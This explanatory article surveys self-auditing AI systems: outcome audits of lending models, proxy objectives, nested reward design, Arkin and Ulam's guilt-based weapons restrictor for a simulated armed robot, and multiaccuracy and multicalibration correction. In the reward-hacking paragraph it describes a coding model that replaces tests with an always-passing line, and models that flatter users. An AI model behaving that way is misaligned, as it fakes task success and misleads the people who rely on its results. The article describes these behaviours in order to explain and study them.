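# Self-auditing AI systems: a second model that reviews a first model's decisions and corrects its objective

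## What a self-auditing system consists of

In a self-auditing AI system, one model makes decisions, and a second model or a checking procedure reviews those decisions and corrects the first model. The review is most informative when it can use later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient fell ill. Engineers have built such systems for robots, health scores, video recommendation and language model training, though they seldom call them self-auditing. These systems are useful because designers have to specify a model's objective in advance, and they often get it wrong in ways that only the results reveal. A second model can review those results faster than people can, but it also needs an objective, which somebody has to set and check.

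A lender might use a model that estimates each applicant's chance of default and approves everyone below a cut-off. A year later, a second program compares the approvals with the repayment records. If it finds that self-employed borrowers defaulted half as often as the model predicted, it lowers their risk estimates, or adds the year's loans to the training data and retrains the model. The approving model is the primary model, and the program that checks it is the auditor. The repayment records are outcome data, which show what happened after the decisions. The auditor's update channel is whatever it is allowed to change, in this case the risk estimates or the training data.

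Banks already do something close to this with human staff. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, uses the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. It lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses when the two remain too far apart. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI. In a self-auditing system, a program does the comparing and at least some of the correcting that a bank's validation team would do.

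### Missing outcomes and forbidden repairs

Outcome data are rarely complete. A lender cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. In the 2012 cohort, 53,367 of 390,644 applications became loans, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. The other 337,277 applications were refused and have no repayment outcome. An auditor can calculate a default rate of about 16 per cent, but it covers only about one application in seven. The auditor also cannot safely assume that the refused applicants resemble the approved ones, because 180,903 applications came from people with credit scores below 660, the lender's minimum, and none of these led to a loan.

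Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also occurs outside lending. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

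Retraining may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which the model is a single number. Every positive setting of that number admits only one type of applicant, and all the admitted applicants turn out well. The largest allowed setting always looks best on those records, and retraining on accepted cases never adds data that could contradict this.

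An auditor can estimate a range for the outcomes it cannot see. Mansouri's method does this by assuming a limit on how much the odds of default differ between observed and hidden cases with the same recorded features. If half of the observed borrowers default and the odds may differ by up to a factor of two, the hidden default rate is between one third and two thirds. Only hidden outcomes or a stronger assumption can narrow that range, so collecting more records of approved loans does not help. In a test on loans whose known repayment outcomes Mansouri had masked, revealing a well-chosen 16 per cent of the hidden outcomes removed a median 61 per cent of the estimated ambiguity about the model's largest errors, compared with 16 per cent when the same number were revealed at random.

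The update channel can also exclude the change that would correct a fault. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, compared 79,251 loans from an American online lending platform with the monthly repayments. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers; loans to men earned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1. Differences in risk did not explain these gaps, since the platform aimed for higher returns from riskier groups, but Black and male borrowers were riskier and returned less. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs, and traced the gaps in part to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender to the inputs would correct the estimates, but it would break US fair-lending law.

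### Objectives, proxies and rewards

Training repeatedly adjusts a model to make some quantity, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. For the loan model, the objective might be the average gap between predicted and actual defaults, which training reduces. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting and receiving scores, called rewards. Training increases the reward, and the resulting way of acting is called the model's policy.

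Almost every objective is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want. A lender may want sound loans that people can afford, but have to measure payments received within a year instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward, for a given input and output. Nobody can calculate this gap directly, because the true objective cannot be observed.

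For chatbots, developers have to build even the proxy, because no formula scores how helpful an answer is. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a separate network on those choices to give any answer a single score. This network is called a reward model, and its scores serve as the reward when developers train the chatbot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early recipe behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 prompts to train the chatbot against it. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, because too much optimisation against the reward model does harm.

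That harm is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward without doing what the designers meant it to measure. The essay *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a coding model that earns points when its program passes a set of tests, and gets them by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Milder forms, such as padding an answer or agreeing with whatever the user believes, are harder to spot. According to Wang and colleagues, higher scores go with better answers at first, but strong optimisation then moves the model towards unusual outputs. The reward model was trained on few such outputs, so superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

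### Two nested problems

An auditor that may change the reward has a problem to solve that contains the primary model's problem inside it:

$$\pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi; r)$$

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} F(\pi_r)$$

The first line describes the primary model. $\pi$ is a policy, $r$ is a reward, and $J(\pi; r)$ is the total reward that the policy collects. "Arg max" means "the choice that makes what follows as large as possible", so $\pi_r$ is the best policy under $r$. The second line describes the auditor. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards it may choose from, $F$ is an outer measure of the resulting policy's performance, and $\hat{r}$ is the reward whose policy does best on $F$. If the auditor adds a correction to an existing reward, $r$ stands for the corrected version.

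An example with invented numbers illustrates the two lines. A lender has 100 applicants and can adopt a lenient, moderate or strict policy. A repaid loan earns $100, a default costs $500, and $F$ is the profit after a year. Reward A gives one point for each borrower who makes the first three payments on time. Reward B gives the same points but subtracts four for each loan to someone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. The lenient policy makes ten such loans, the moderate policy three and the strict policy none.

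| Policy | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Points under A | Points under B | Profit ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 68 | 12 | 78 | 38 | $800 |
| Moderate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 59 | 47 | $3,600 |
| Strict | 30 | 29 | 1 | 30 | 30 | $2,400 |

Training on reward A produces the lenient policy, which scores highest under that reward, with 78 points. Most of that policy's defaults come after the third payment, when reward A no longer counts them. Training on reward B produces the moderate policy, which scores 47 points. The auditor then compares the policies' profits, $800 for the lenient policy and $3,600 for the moderate one, and chooses reward B. It ignores the difference between 78 and 47 points because scores under different rewards aren't comparable.

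One reason for the auditor to give the primary model a reward other than $F$ is that $F$ can take too long to measure. The lender can compute reward B after three months but has to wait a year to know the profit. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that a different reward can be better even when $F$ is available at every step. They based their setup on evolution, with fitness as $F$. Their simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

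The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one rewarded the agent for not being hungry and penalized being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) slightly more than being hungry alone (−0.01). It beat every reward function based only on hunger. An agent with a finite lifetime apparently learns more when its reward also penalizes thirst than when it reflects fitness alone. Fitness depended a good deal on the size of the thirst penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent was seldom thirsty but achieved little fitness.

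The same structure appears in current work on automated reward design, where a language model proposes the candidate rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) both replace the perfect maximum in the first line with the policy that a given training algorithm produces. This is more realistic because the auditor has to judge the policy it gets. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $F$ is the agent's score on levels outside its training set, so the outer problem favours rewards that teach transferable behaviour.

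None of this makes $F$ the true objective. If the lender's $F$ measures loans only through month twelve, the auditor will select a reward that produces loans that fail in month thirteen, and it will do so more reliably the better it searches. Nesting helps to the extent that $F$ is closer to what people want than $r$ is, or harder to exploit.

### Critics, reviewers and auditors

Machine learning writers use overlapping names for components with quite different powers. *Reward Function Design* treats "learned value function", "learned reward model" and "learned critic" as names for one thing. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) strictly distinguishes the reward model from the critic, and its vocabulary is more useful for self-auditing.

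In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward is still to come. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, divides the critic itself into a fixed part, which assigns the basic reward, and an adaptive part, which learns to predict the sum

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

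where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward one step from now and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives less weight to rewards further off. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a single reward of 10 three steps ahead, the correct prediction is 8.1. This helps with delay. A move in backgammon may decide a game that ends much later, and the critic's estimate shows at once whether the move improved the player's prospects. What counts as winning stays the same.

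The adaptive critic therefore keeps learning without changing the objective. Besta and colleagues describe the same arrangement in the training of language models, where the reward model stays frozen but the critic must be updated because the policy's expected reward changes as the policy improves. GRPO, a widely used training method, trains the policy to maximise a reward without a critic. The frozen reward model supplies an objective but never revises it, so it is not an auditor either.

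A reviewer changes a single output. Suppose a second model reads a loan refusal, finds that the primary model misread the applicant's income, and approves the loan. The primary model has not changed, so it will make the same mistake with the next applicant who has the same kind of payslip. A reviewer is therefore an auditor with the smallest possible update channel. It often has to work before the decision has had any outcome, with little more information than the primary model had.

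An auditor with broader influence over the primary model changes what that model is trained to pursue. It might relabel the training data, alter the reward, or change a lending model's target from "paid for a year" to "repaid in full". Its corrections, good or bad, then carry over to later cases of the same kind. Checking this auditor's work therefore means testing the whole retrained model, whereas a reviewer's work can be checked by looking at individual decisions.

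### Five questions for any self-auditing system

Self-auditing systems differ in what data the auditor has access to, what it optimises, and what it may change. In lending, an auditor with repayment records can discover an error that nobody suspected, while one with only the application can do no more than check the same form more carefully. An auditor whose objective is to cut defaults can succeed by having the lender refuse nearly everyone. The lending audit by Coots and colleagues shows that what an auditor may change can depend on law as much as on engineering.

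The auditor also needs a check, which may be a person, another model or a held-out test (one that nobody used to tune either model). This is true even if nothing games the scores, because the top score among many noisy ones is partly luck. Jaswal and colleagues chose among 30 candidates using three training runs each, then retrained the winners from scratch ten times before reporting how well they did.

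A rise in $F$ is by itself weak evidence that errors fell, because the auditor was designed to raise $F$. Fewer mistakes than the uncorrected primary model makes, on outcomes the auditor never optimised, would be much stronger evidence.

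## A military robot that restricts itself after unexpected damage

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, built an early system that checks the outcome of a decision and makes a correction in response. Their paper *An ethical adaptor* (2009) describes software that takes weapons away from a simulated armed robot when its attacks do more damage than the robot predicted. Arkin and Ulam wrote the software's few rules and table of weights by hand, so people can work out what it would do in a given case. Some later auditors learn their corrections from data instead.

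### A veto before firing and a check afterwards

The adaptor is part of a larger design that includes another safeguard, the ethical governor, which acts before the robot fires. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. When the robot's controller proposes an attack, the ethical governor checks it against a list of prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations, drawn from the rules of engagement alone. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation requires it. Otherwise, it searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little damage to anything else. If every option would do too much collateral damage for a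 target of that importance, the robot does not fire.

In one simulated mission, a drone came across enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The controller ordered an attack, as it did for every enemy target it identified. The governor suppressed the order because one of the prohibitions protected cultural landmarks, including the cemetery, and it passed the reason on to the human commander.

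The governor bases its review only on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the governor will permit an attack it should have blocked. The adaptor deals with that case after the attack.

### How the guilt value rises

Arkin and Ulam call the adaptor's running total, a number in the robot's software, "guilt". Arkin and colleagues say they do not mean that the robot feels anything.

Before each attack, the governor's damage estimator predicts the harm to civilians, friendly troops and civilian buildings. After the attack, the robot assesses the actual harm from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor then compares the two figures for each kind of harm. Guilt rises when

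$$d - \hat{d} > t$$

where $d$ is the actual damage, $\hat{d}$ is the predicted damage and $t$ is a tolerance. With a tolerance of zero for civilian deaths, one unpredicted death is enough. Criticism from a human operator can also raise the total.

The size of the increase comes from a formula that Arkin and Ulam adapted from psychology. Smits and De Boeck had modelled the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation, and the adaptor uses nearly the same expression for an amount:

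$$\text{Guilt}_{ij} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i)$$

$$\beta_j = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \sigma_k \beta_{jk} + \tau$$

Here $i$ is the robot and $j$ is the situation, in this case one attack. The four quantities $\beta_{jk}$ measure different kinds of harm, and each has a weight $\sigma_k$. The term $\tau$ is an adjustment from the operator, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold fixed for each robot at the start of the mission. The factor $a_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the mission becomes more important. The prototype set $a_j$ to 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

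The total controls which weapons the robot may use. Arkin and Ulam grouped the weapons into classes by destructive power and gave each class a guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive. When the total passes a class's threshold, the robot can no longer use that class for the rest of the mission. At a fixed maximum, it can no longer use any weapons, though it can stay in the field for work such as reconnaissance.

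### The simulated mission

Arkin and colleagues demonstrate the adaptor on an unmanned rotorcraft patrolling between two zones where it may attack enemy fighters. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission has medium importance, and the maximum guilt is 100.

In the first zone the robot drops a bomb on an enemy unit, having predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that the bomb killed two civilians, and the robot's own sensors show a badly damaged civilian building nearby. The adaptor treats each of these as an underestimate of one step and adds up the guilt:

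| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt added (after multiplying by 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |
| Total | | | 57.75 |

The calculation leaves out $\theta_i$ and $\tau$, which is the same as setting both to zero. The new total of 57.75 is above the threshold for bombs, so the robot can no longer use them, but it keeps flying.

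In the second zone, the robot attacks with Hellfire missiles, the most destructive weapon it has left. The damage again exceeds the prediction, and more civilians are among the casualties. This attack must have added at least 42.25 points of guilt, because guilt reaches the maximum. The adaptor then disables every remaining weapon.

The table shows that the adaptor responds far more to misjudgement than to death. The two deaths themselves account for 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and they would have added no more than that if the robot had predicted them and the target had been important enough to allow them.

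The adaptor also did not prevent the second group of casualties. The first attack may have been bad luck, or it may have revealed a fault in the damage estimator. The adaptor cannot tell which, and it does not change the estimator in either case. The robot therefore entered the second zone with a smaller weapon but the same way of predicting damage. Arkin told Weng (2017), in the interview *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that the aim was to make the robot less likely to release the weapon again in similar circumstances. The mechanism is cruder than that because it withdraws a class of weapons in all circumstances.

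Arkin and colleagues planned a post-mission review that would examine why guilt had risen and might add new prohibitions to the governor's list. They had not implemented the review.

### Corrections that can only restrict

The guilt total can rise but never fall during a mission, and good results do not restore the robot's access to a weapon. Arkin told Weng that his team had deliberately avoided using machine learning in the field because they feared a robot would begin to generalise about what counted as a target. He was less concerned about learning after a mission.

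This guarantees that the adaptor cannot leave the robot with more permission to use force than it had at the start, even if the damage reports are false or the weights are badly chosen. The guarantee matters because nobody has tested the auditor in the field. A false report of civilian deaths may still deprive the army of a weapon it should have kept.

The drawback is that the adaptor cannot correct a robot that has become too cautious. The effects of false alarms are permanent, so enough of them will disarm a robot that has done nothing wrong, even if friendly troops depend on it. The adaptor also assesses damage only after an attack, so it would not detect that a robot had wrongly held its fire. Similarly, a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

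The guarantee also does not cover harm that the damage assessment misses. In the simulated mission, ground forces discovered the two deaths. If nobody had been there to report them, the adaptor would have counted only the damaged building and added 18.75 points instead of 57.75. A mistake that affects both the prediction and the assessment is worse. If the robot takes a civilian for a fighter both before and after the attack, the two agree and guilt does not rise.

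Operators can restore the robot's access to greater force only by overriding the restriction. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that two people would have to approve the use of a weapon after the robot had refused to use it, and that military lawyers would receive a message for later review. Amanda Sharkey reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017) that the philosopher Matthias argued that the governor is really an adviser if the military can overrule it. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Matthias also objected to the comparison with Watt's device. The owner of a steam engine has no reason to want it to run out of control, but the people who design and operate an armed robot have a conflict of interest, because an army may well want to make an attack that the governor forbids.

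### Who chose the numbers

Arkin and colleagues say the designer assigned the weights "arbitrarily" and that the values are placeholders, not recommendations for real missions. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the adaptor's behaviour depends heavily on these values. If the maximum had been 50 instead of 100, the first attack would have disarmed the robot and the second would not have happened.

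The factor for military importance has a similar effect. The first attack would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance. It would take three such attacks to reach 100 on the high-importance mission, compared with two on the medium one. Importance also determines how much civilian harm counts as excessive. People assign these ratings, so anyone who rates a mission or a target as more important also weakens the auditor.

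Arkin and colleagues suggest that simulations, or a reinforcement learning method yet to be developed, could set many of the values. Either way, someone would still have to decide how much civilian harm is acceptable for a given military gain. For now, arbitrary weights take the place of that judgement.

### The evidence and the main objection

All the evidence for the adaptor comes from simulation. In the demonstration, guilt rose and weapons switched off as the designers intended. But the weights were invented and the mission was scripted, so the demonstration cannot show that the adaptor would reduce civilian deaths. Arkin and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept, and Arkin told Weng that the system was not meant for the field. His group has since adapted the governor and the adaptor for a robot that watches for strain between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers.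 In 2017 the group was testing the new governor with older volunteers, before any trial with patients.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, raised the most serious objection. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argued that Arkin's software cannot itself distinguish a civilian from a combatant and relies on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. He doubted that machines would ever make this distinction as well as soldiers. He also wrote that the guilt variable works like a thermostat and that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. Arkin had described the project's aim as an artificial "conscience" in its final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). Sharkey feared that words like "guilt" and "conscience" would persuade politicians and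 generals that robots could reason morally, and he called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting.

A weapons disabler could be worth having whatever it is called. The complaint about sensing is an objection to the mechanism itself, because the adaptor cannot respond to civilian deaths that nobody has recognised as such. Arkin and colleagues had already conceded much of this point. They assume that targets are identified accurately, and acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations.

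In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin does not expect military robots to behave perfectly, but he is convinced that they can behave better than human soldiers. A robot need not fire early to protect itself, it does not act out of anger or fear, and it may eventually have better sensors. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants. Even so, he lists identifying targets and adapting a robot's constraints after a violation among the "daunting problems" that remain. Robots that match or outperform soldiers might still not satisfy the public, since 66 per cent of respondents to a survey by Arkin's project wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers.

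In a later published debate, Arkin proposed limiting such weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He told Weng that the weapons were unsuitable for modern counter-insurgency. Limiting the missions addresses part of Sharkey's objection, because a robot guarding an empty border strip has fewer chances to mistake a civilian for a fighter. It helps much less in a mission like the simulated one, where the robot caused two civilian deaths it had not predicted and people on the ground had to find them.

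## Auditors that find where a predictor errs and correct it

Arkin and Ulam's adaptor did not change the robot's damage estimator, even when the estimator's predictions were wrong. An auditor can instead use such errors to correct the predictions. Statisticians call the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome the residual. If the residuals show that the primary model's predictions for some group of cases are mostly too high, a second model that can recognise the group can lower them.

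*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes an algorithm called Multiaccuracy Boost. A simple learner, called the auditor, searches for groups whose predictions are too high or too low on average, and the algorithm then corrects the predictions for each group it finds. The auditor needs the primary model's outputs and some cases with known outcomes, but not the model's code or weights. A customer could therefore audit a commercial service whose owner has no reason to retrain it. The paper's motivating example is the Gender Shades study, which tested three commercial programs that predict a person's gender from a photograph. All three were about 90 per cent accurate overall, but they were up to 34 percentage points less accurate on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men.

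### What multiaccuracy requires

A model is multiaccurate if its residuals roughly average out to zero under every test in a chosen collection:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x))\big] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability for person $x$, and $y(x)$ is the recorded outcome, 0 or 1. $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$ means the average over the population $D$ that the labelled cases come from. $C$ is the collection of tests, each of which gives every person a weight between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The simplest test gives members of a group a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. For this test, the left-hand side is the group's average residual multiplied by its share of the population. A second test, which gives members a weight of −1 instead, detects underestimates.

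The groups may overlap, and nobody has to list them one by one. If $C$ contains every combination of four features, it covers groups defined by race, gender and any two other characteristics together. $C$ cannot contain every conceivable test, because a model that passed them all would have to predict every outcome perfectly, which it could not learn to do from a small sample. The guarantee therefore covers only groups that the auditor can learn to recognise.

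### One round by hand

The algorithm begins by splitting the population in two, according to whether the primary model's initial prediction was above one half. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a fresh sample of labelled cases and calculate the residuals.
2. Fit the auditor to the residuals three times, once for the whole population and once for each half.
3. Keep the fitted function $h$ that has the largest average product with the residuals.
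4. If that average is at most $\alpha$, stop.
5. Otherwise, correct the predictions in that part of the population and start another round.

The correction multiplies the odds of each prediction:

$$\frac{f_{t+1}(x)}{1 - f_{t+1}(x)} = e^{-\eta h(x)} \cdot \frac{f_t(x)}{1 - f_t(x)}$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how large each correction is. The correction lowers the odds where $h$ is positive, because the predictions there were too high, and raises the odds where $h$ is negative.

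Suppose a lender has records for 100 borrowers, and the auditor can only test whether a borrower is salaried or self-employed. In this invented example, $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.5.

| Borrowers | Number | Predicted risk of default | Actual defaults | Predicted minus actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, lower half | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Self-employed, lower half | 20 | 0.4 | 4 | +4 |
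| Salaried, upper half | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 0 |
| Self-employed, upper half | 10 | 0.6 | 9 | −3 |

Across the whole population, the model predicts one default too many among the self-employed, or 0.01 per borrower, which is within the tolerance. In the lower half the excess is four defaults, or 0.04, and in the upper half the shortfall is three, or 0.03. The algorithm corrects the 20 self-employed borrowers in the lower half first. Their odds fall from 0.667 to 0.404, which lowers their predicted risk from 0.40 to 0.29 and leaves an excess of 0.018. If fresh data show the same default rates, a second round raises the predicted risk of the ten self-employed borrowers in the upper half from 0.60 to 0.71. The third audit then finds no error above 0.02, and the algorithm stops. Without the initial split, the two errors would have largely cancelled out and the model would have passed the first audit.

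The 20 borrowers still have a predicted risk of 29 per cent, although only 20 per cent of them defaulted. This is allowed because $\alpha$ applies to the population as a whole. Predictions for a group that makes up a fifth of the population can be off by ten percentage points on average, and the model could be completely wrong about a group smaller than 2 per cent and still pass. No prediction crossed 0.5, so a lender that refuses everyone above 0.5 would make the same mistakes as before. A lender with a cut-off of 0.3 would now accept the 20 borrowers.

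### What the proofs guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm must stop. Each correction reduces the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probabilities to what happened. With $\eta$ set to $\alpha/4$, every round reduces the average loss by at least $\alpha^2/16$, and the loss cannot fall below zero. For a tolerance of 0.02 and a starting loss of 0.5, the algorithm must therefore stop within 20,000 rounds. The experiments with a reported count took far fewer, finishing in 5, 7 and 50 rounds. The proof assumes that each round has enough fresh data to estimate the averages closely, and that the auditor can find a test nearly as good as the best one in $C$.

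A second result, which Kim and colleagues call "do no harm", limits how much worse the corrections can make things for a group $S$:

$$\text{er}_S(f) \le 3\,\text{er}_S(f_0) + 4\beta$$

The left-hand side is the share of the group that the corrected model misclassifies, and $f_0$ is the original model. The result holds if the auditor tests for that group specifically and $\alpha$ is at most $\beta$ times the group's share of the population. If the group makes up a fifth of the population and $\alpha$ is 0.01, then $\beta$ is 0.05, and the group's error rate could rise from 2 per cent to 26 per cent without breaking the guarantee. Kim and colleagues call the bound very pessimistic and do not expect any increase in practice.

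The third result turns multiaccuracy into a statement about classification errors. It says that

$$\text{er}_S(f) \le \frac{2(\alpha + \tau)}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the group's minimum share of the population, and $\tau$ measures how far the best test in $C$ is from reproducing the true labels within the group. The 2 appears because a prediction on the wrong side of one half must have a residual of at least one half. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, $\tau$ at 0.02 and $\gamma$ at 0.2, the formula allows an error rate of 30 per cent. Yet a test that answered only yes or no within the group, and had that value of $\tau$, would classify 95 per cent of the group correctly by itself. The proof promises less for the corrected model than the test could deliver alone, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

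### Faces, incomes and simulated diagnoses

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a gender classifier on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities and audited it on two other collections. LFW+a has a similar mix of people to the training set. PPB, which comes from the Gender Shades study, is much more balanced by gender and skin colour. The auditor was a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It received no labels for race or skin colour, though the outcome data included gender, which the classifier had to predict.

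The second task was to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The third used health records from 40,000 people in the UK Biobank, but the disease was invented, with a different formula for each combination of sex and age group. For both tasks, the auditor was a decision tree, and neither the primary model nor the auditor received the features that defined the groups in the results.

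| Task | Group | Error before (%) | Error after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LFW+a | Women | 23.1 | 11.3 |
| | Men | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| | Black women | 20.4 | 8.2 |
| | Black men | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Gender, PPB | Dark-skinned women | 39.8 | 12.5 |
| | Dark-skinned men | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| | Light-skinned women | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| | Light-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Income | Black women | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| | Black men | 15.8 | 13.9 |
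| | White women | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| | White men | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| Simulated diagnosis | Older women | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| | Older men | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| | Younger women | 24.9 | 22.7 |
| | Younger men | 12.8 | 11.6 |

The groups with the highest error rates improved a great deal, but the face results contradict Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the method does not harm groups the model already classified well. On LFW+a, the error rate for men more than quadrupled. Across the 6,880 test faces, the reported rates amount to about 170 fewer errors on women and 136 more on men. The reported overall error fell from 5.4 to 4.1 per cent, but the rates for men and women imply about 4.9. Some trade-off is probably hard to avoid when the model is predicting the group itself, because labelling more doubtful faces "female" corrects some women and misclassifies some men. On PPB, the rise for men is much less certain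 because it represents only about three people.

Error fell in every group on the other two tasks. On the income task, it fell most for white men, who were the majority and had the highest error rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training of the primary models may explain some of these gains, since a weak model makes more errors for an auditor to correct.

People who have access to the primary model can sometimes do better by retraining it. When Kim and colleagues retrained the last two layers of the face classifier on the same audit data, its overall error on PPB fell to 2.2 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for Multiaccuracy Boost. Multiaccuracy Boost did better when labelled data were very scarce.

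The results also depended on which representation of the data the auditor used. In the main face experiment, it used a compressed version of each image, made by a separate network that had learned to reconstruct faces. When it used the classifier's own internal layers instead, the error for dark-skinned women on PPB rose from 12.5 per cent to 13.6 or 17.0 per cent, depending on the layer. A classifier trained on unbalanced data may discard details, such as skin colour, that would help the auditor find its mistakes.

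Developers can also use the auditor to find out what is wrong with a model. In the first round on PPB, the three faces the auditor scored highest were all women, and those it scored lowest were all men in suits, which suggests that the classifier relied heavily on suits to recognise men. After one correction, the highest-scoring faces were all dark-skinned women.

### From multiaccuracy to multicalibration

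Multiaccuracy can miss errors in opposite directions because they cancel out within a group. Suppose half of a lender's self-employed borrowers have a 10 per cent risk of default and the other half have a 50 per cent risk. A model that predicts 50 per cent for the first half and 10 per cent for the second still gets the group's average right, at 30 per cent, so it passes the test for self-employed borrowers.

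Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger condition called multicalibration. It requires the residuals to average out among people who received the same prediction, as well as across the group:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x)) \mid f(x) = v\big] \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and every value } v$$

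The reversed model fails this condition, because only 10 per cent of the borrowers it gives a 50 per cent risk actually default. A model that predicts 30 per cent for every self-employed borrower still passes if "self-employed" is the only group in $C$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a lender could discriminate this way, treating a group's reliable members like its average member. They propose making $C$ much richer, so that if some test in $C$ can pick out the reliable borrowers from the recorded data, the model has to be right about them too. They also prove that a model can be made multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

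The stronger condition needs more data. The standard algorithms sort predictions into buckets in every round and correct each bucket separately, so every bucket needs enough cases. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) say that standard methods need around $1/\varepsilon^4$ cases for a permitted error of $\varepsilon$. Halving the permitted error would therefore take about 16 times as much data.

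The cases set aside for the auditor could instead have been used to train the primary model. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested whether setting them aside is worthwhile in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on tabular data, images and text. On tabular data, the algorithms did not improve simple neural networks' calibration in the worst-calibrated group beyond what ordinary training achieved. They were also sensitive to their settings and prone to overfitting. They helped models that were badly calibrated initially, as well as large image and language models.

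Even an accurate predictor can need an audit. In simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, often had a lower overall error than a linear model but could still be more biased within subgroups.

### MCGrad at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration system that Meta runs on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. Many of Meta's engineers had struggled to say which groups a model should protect. With MCGrad, they list only the relevant features, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the groups.

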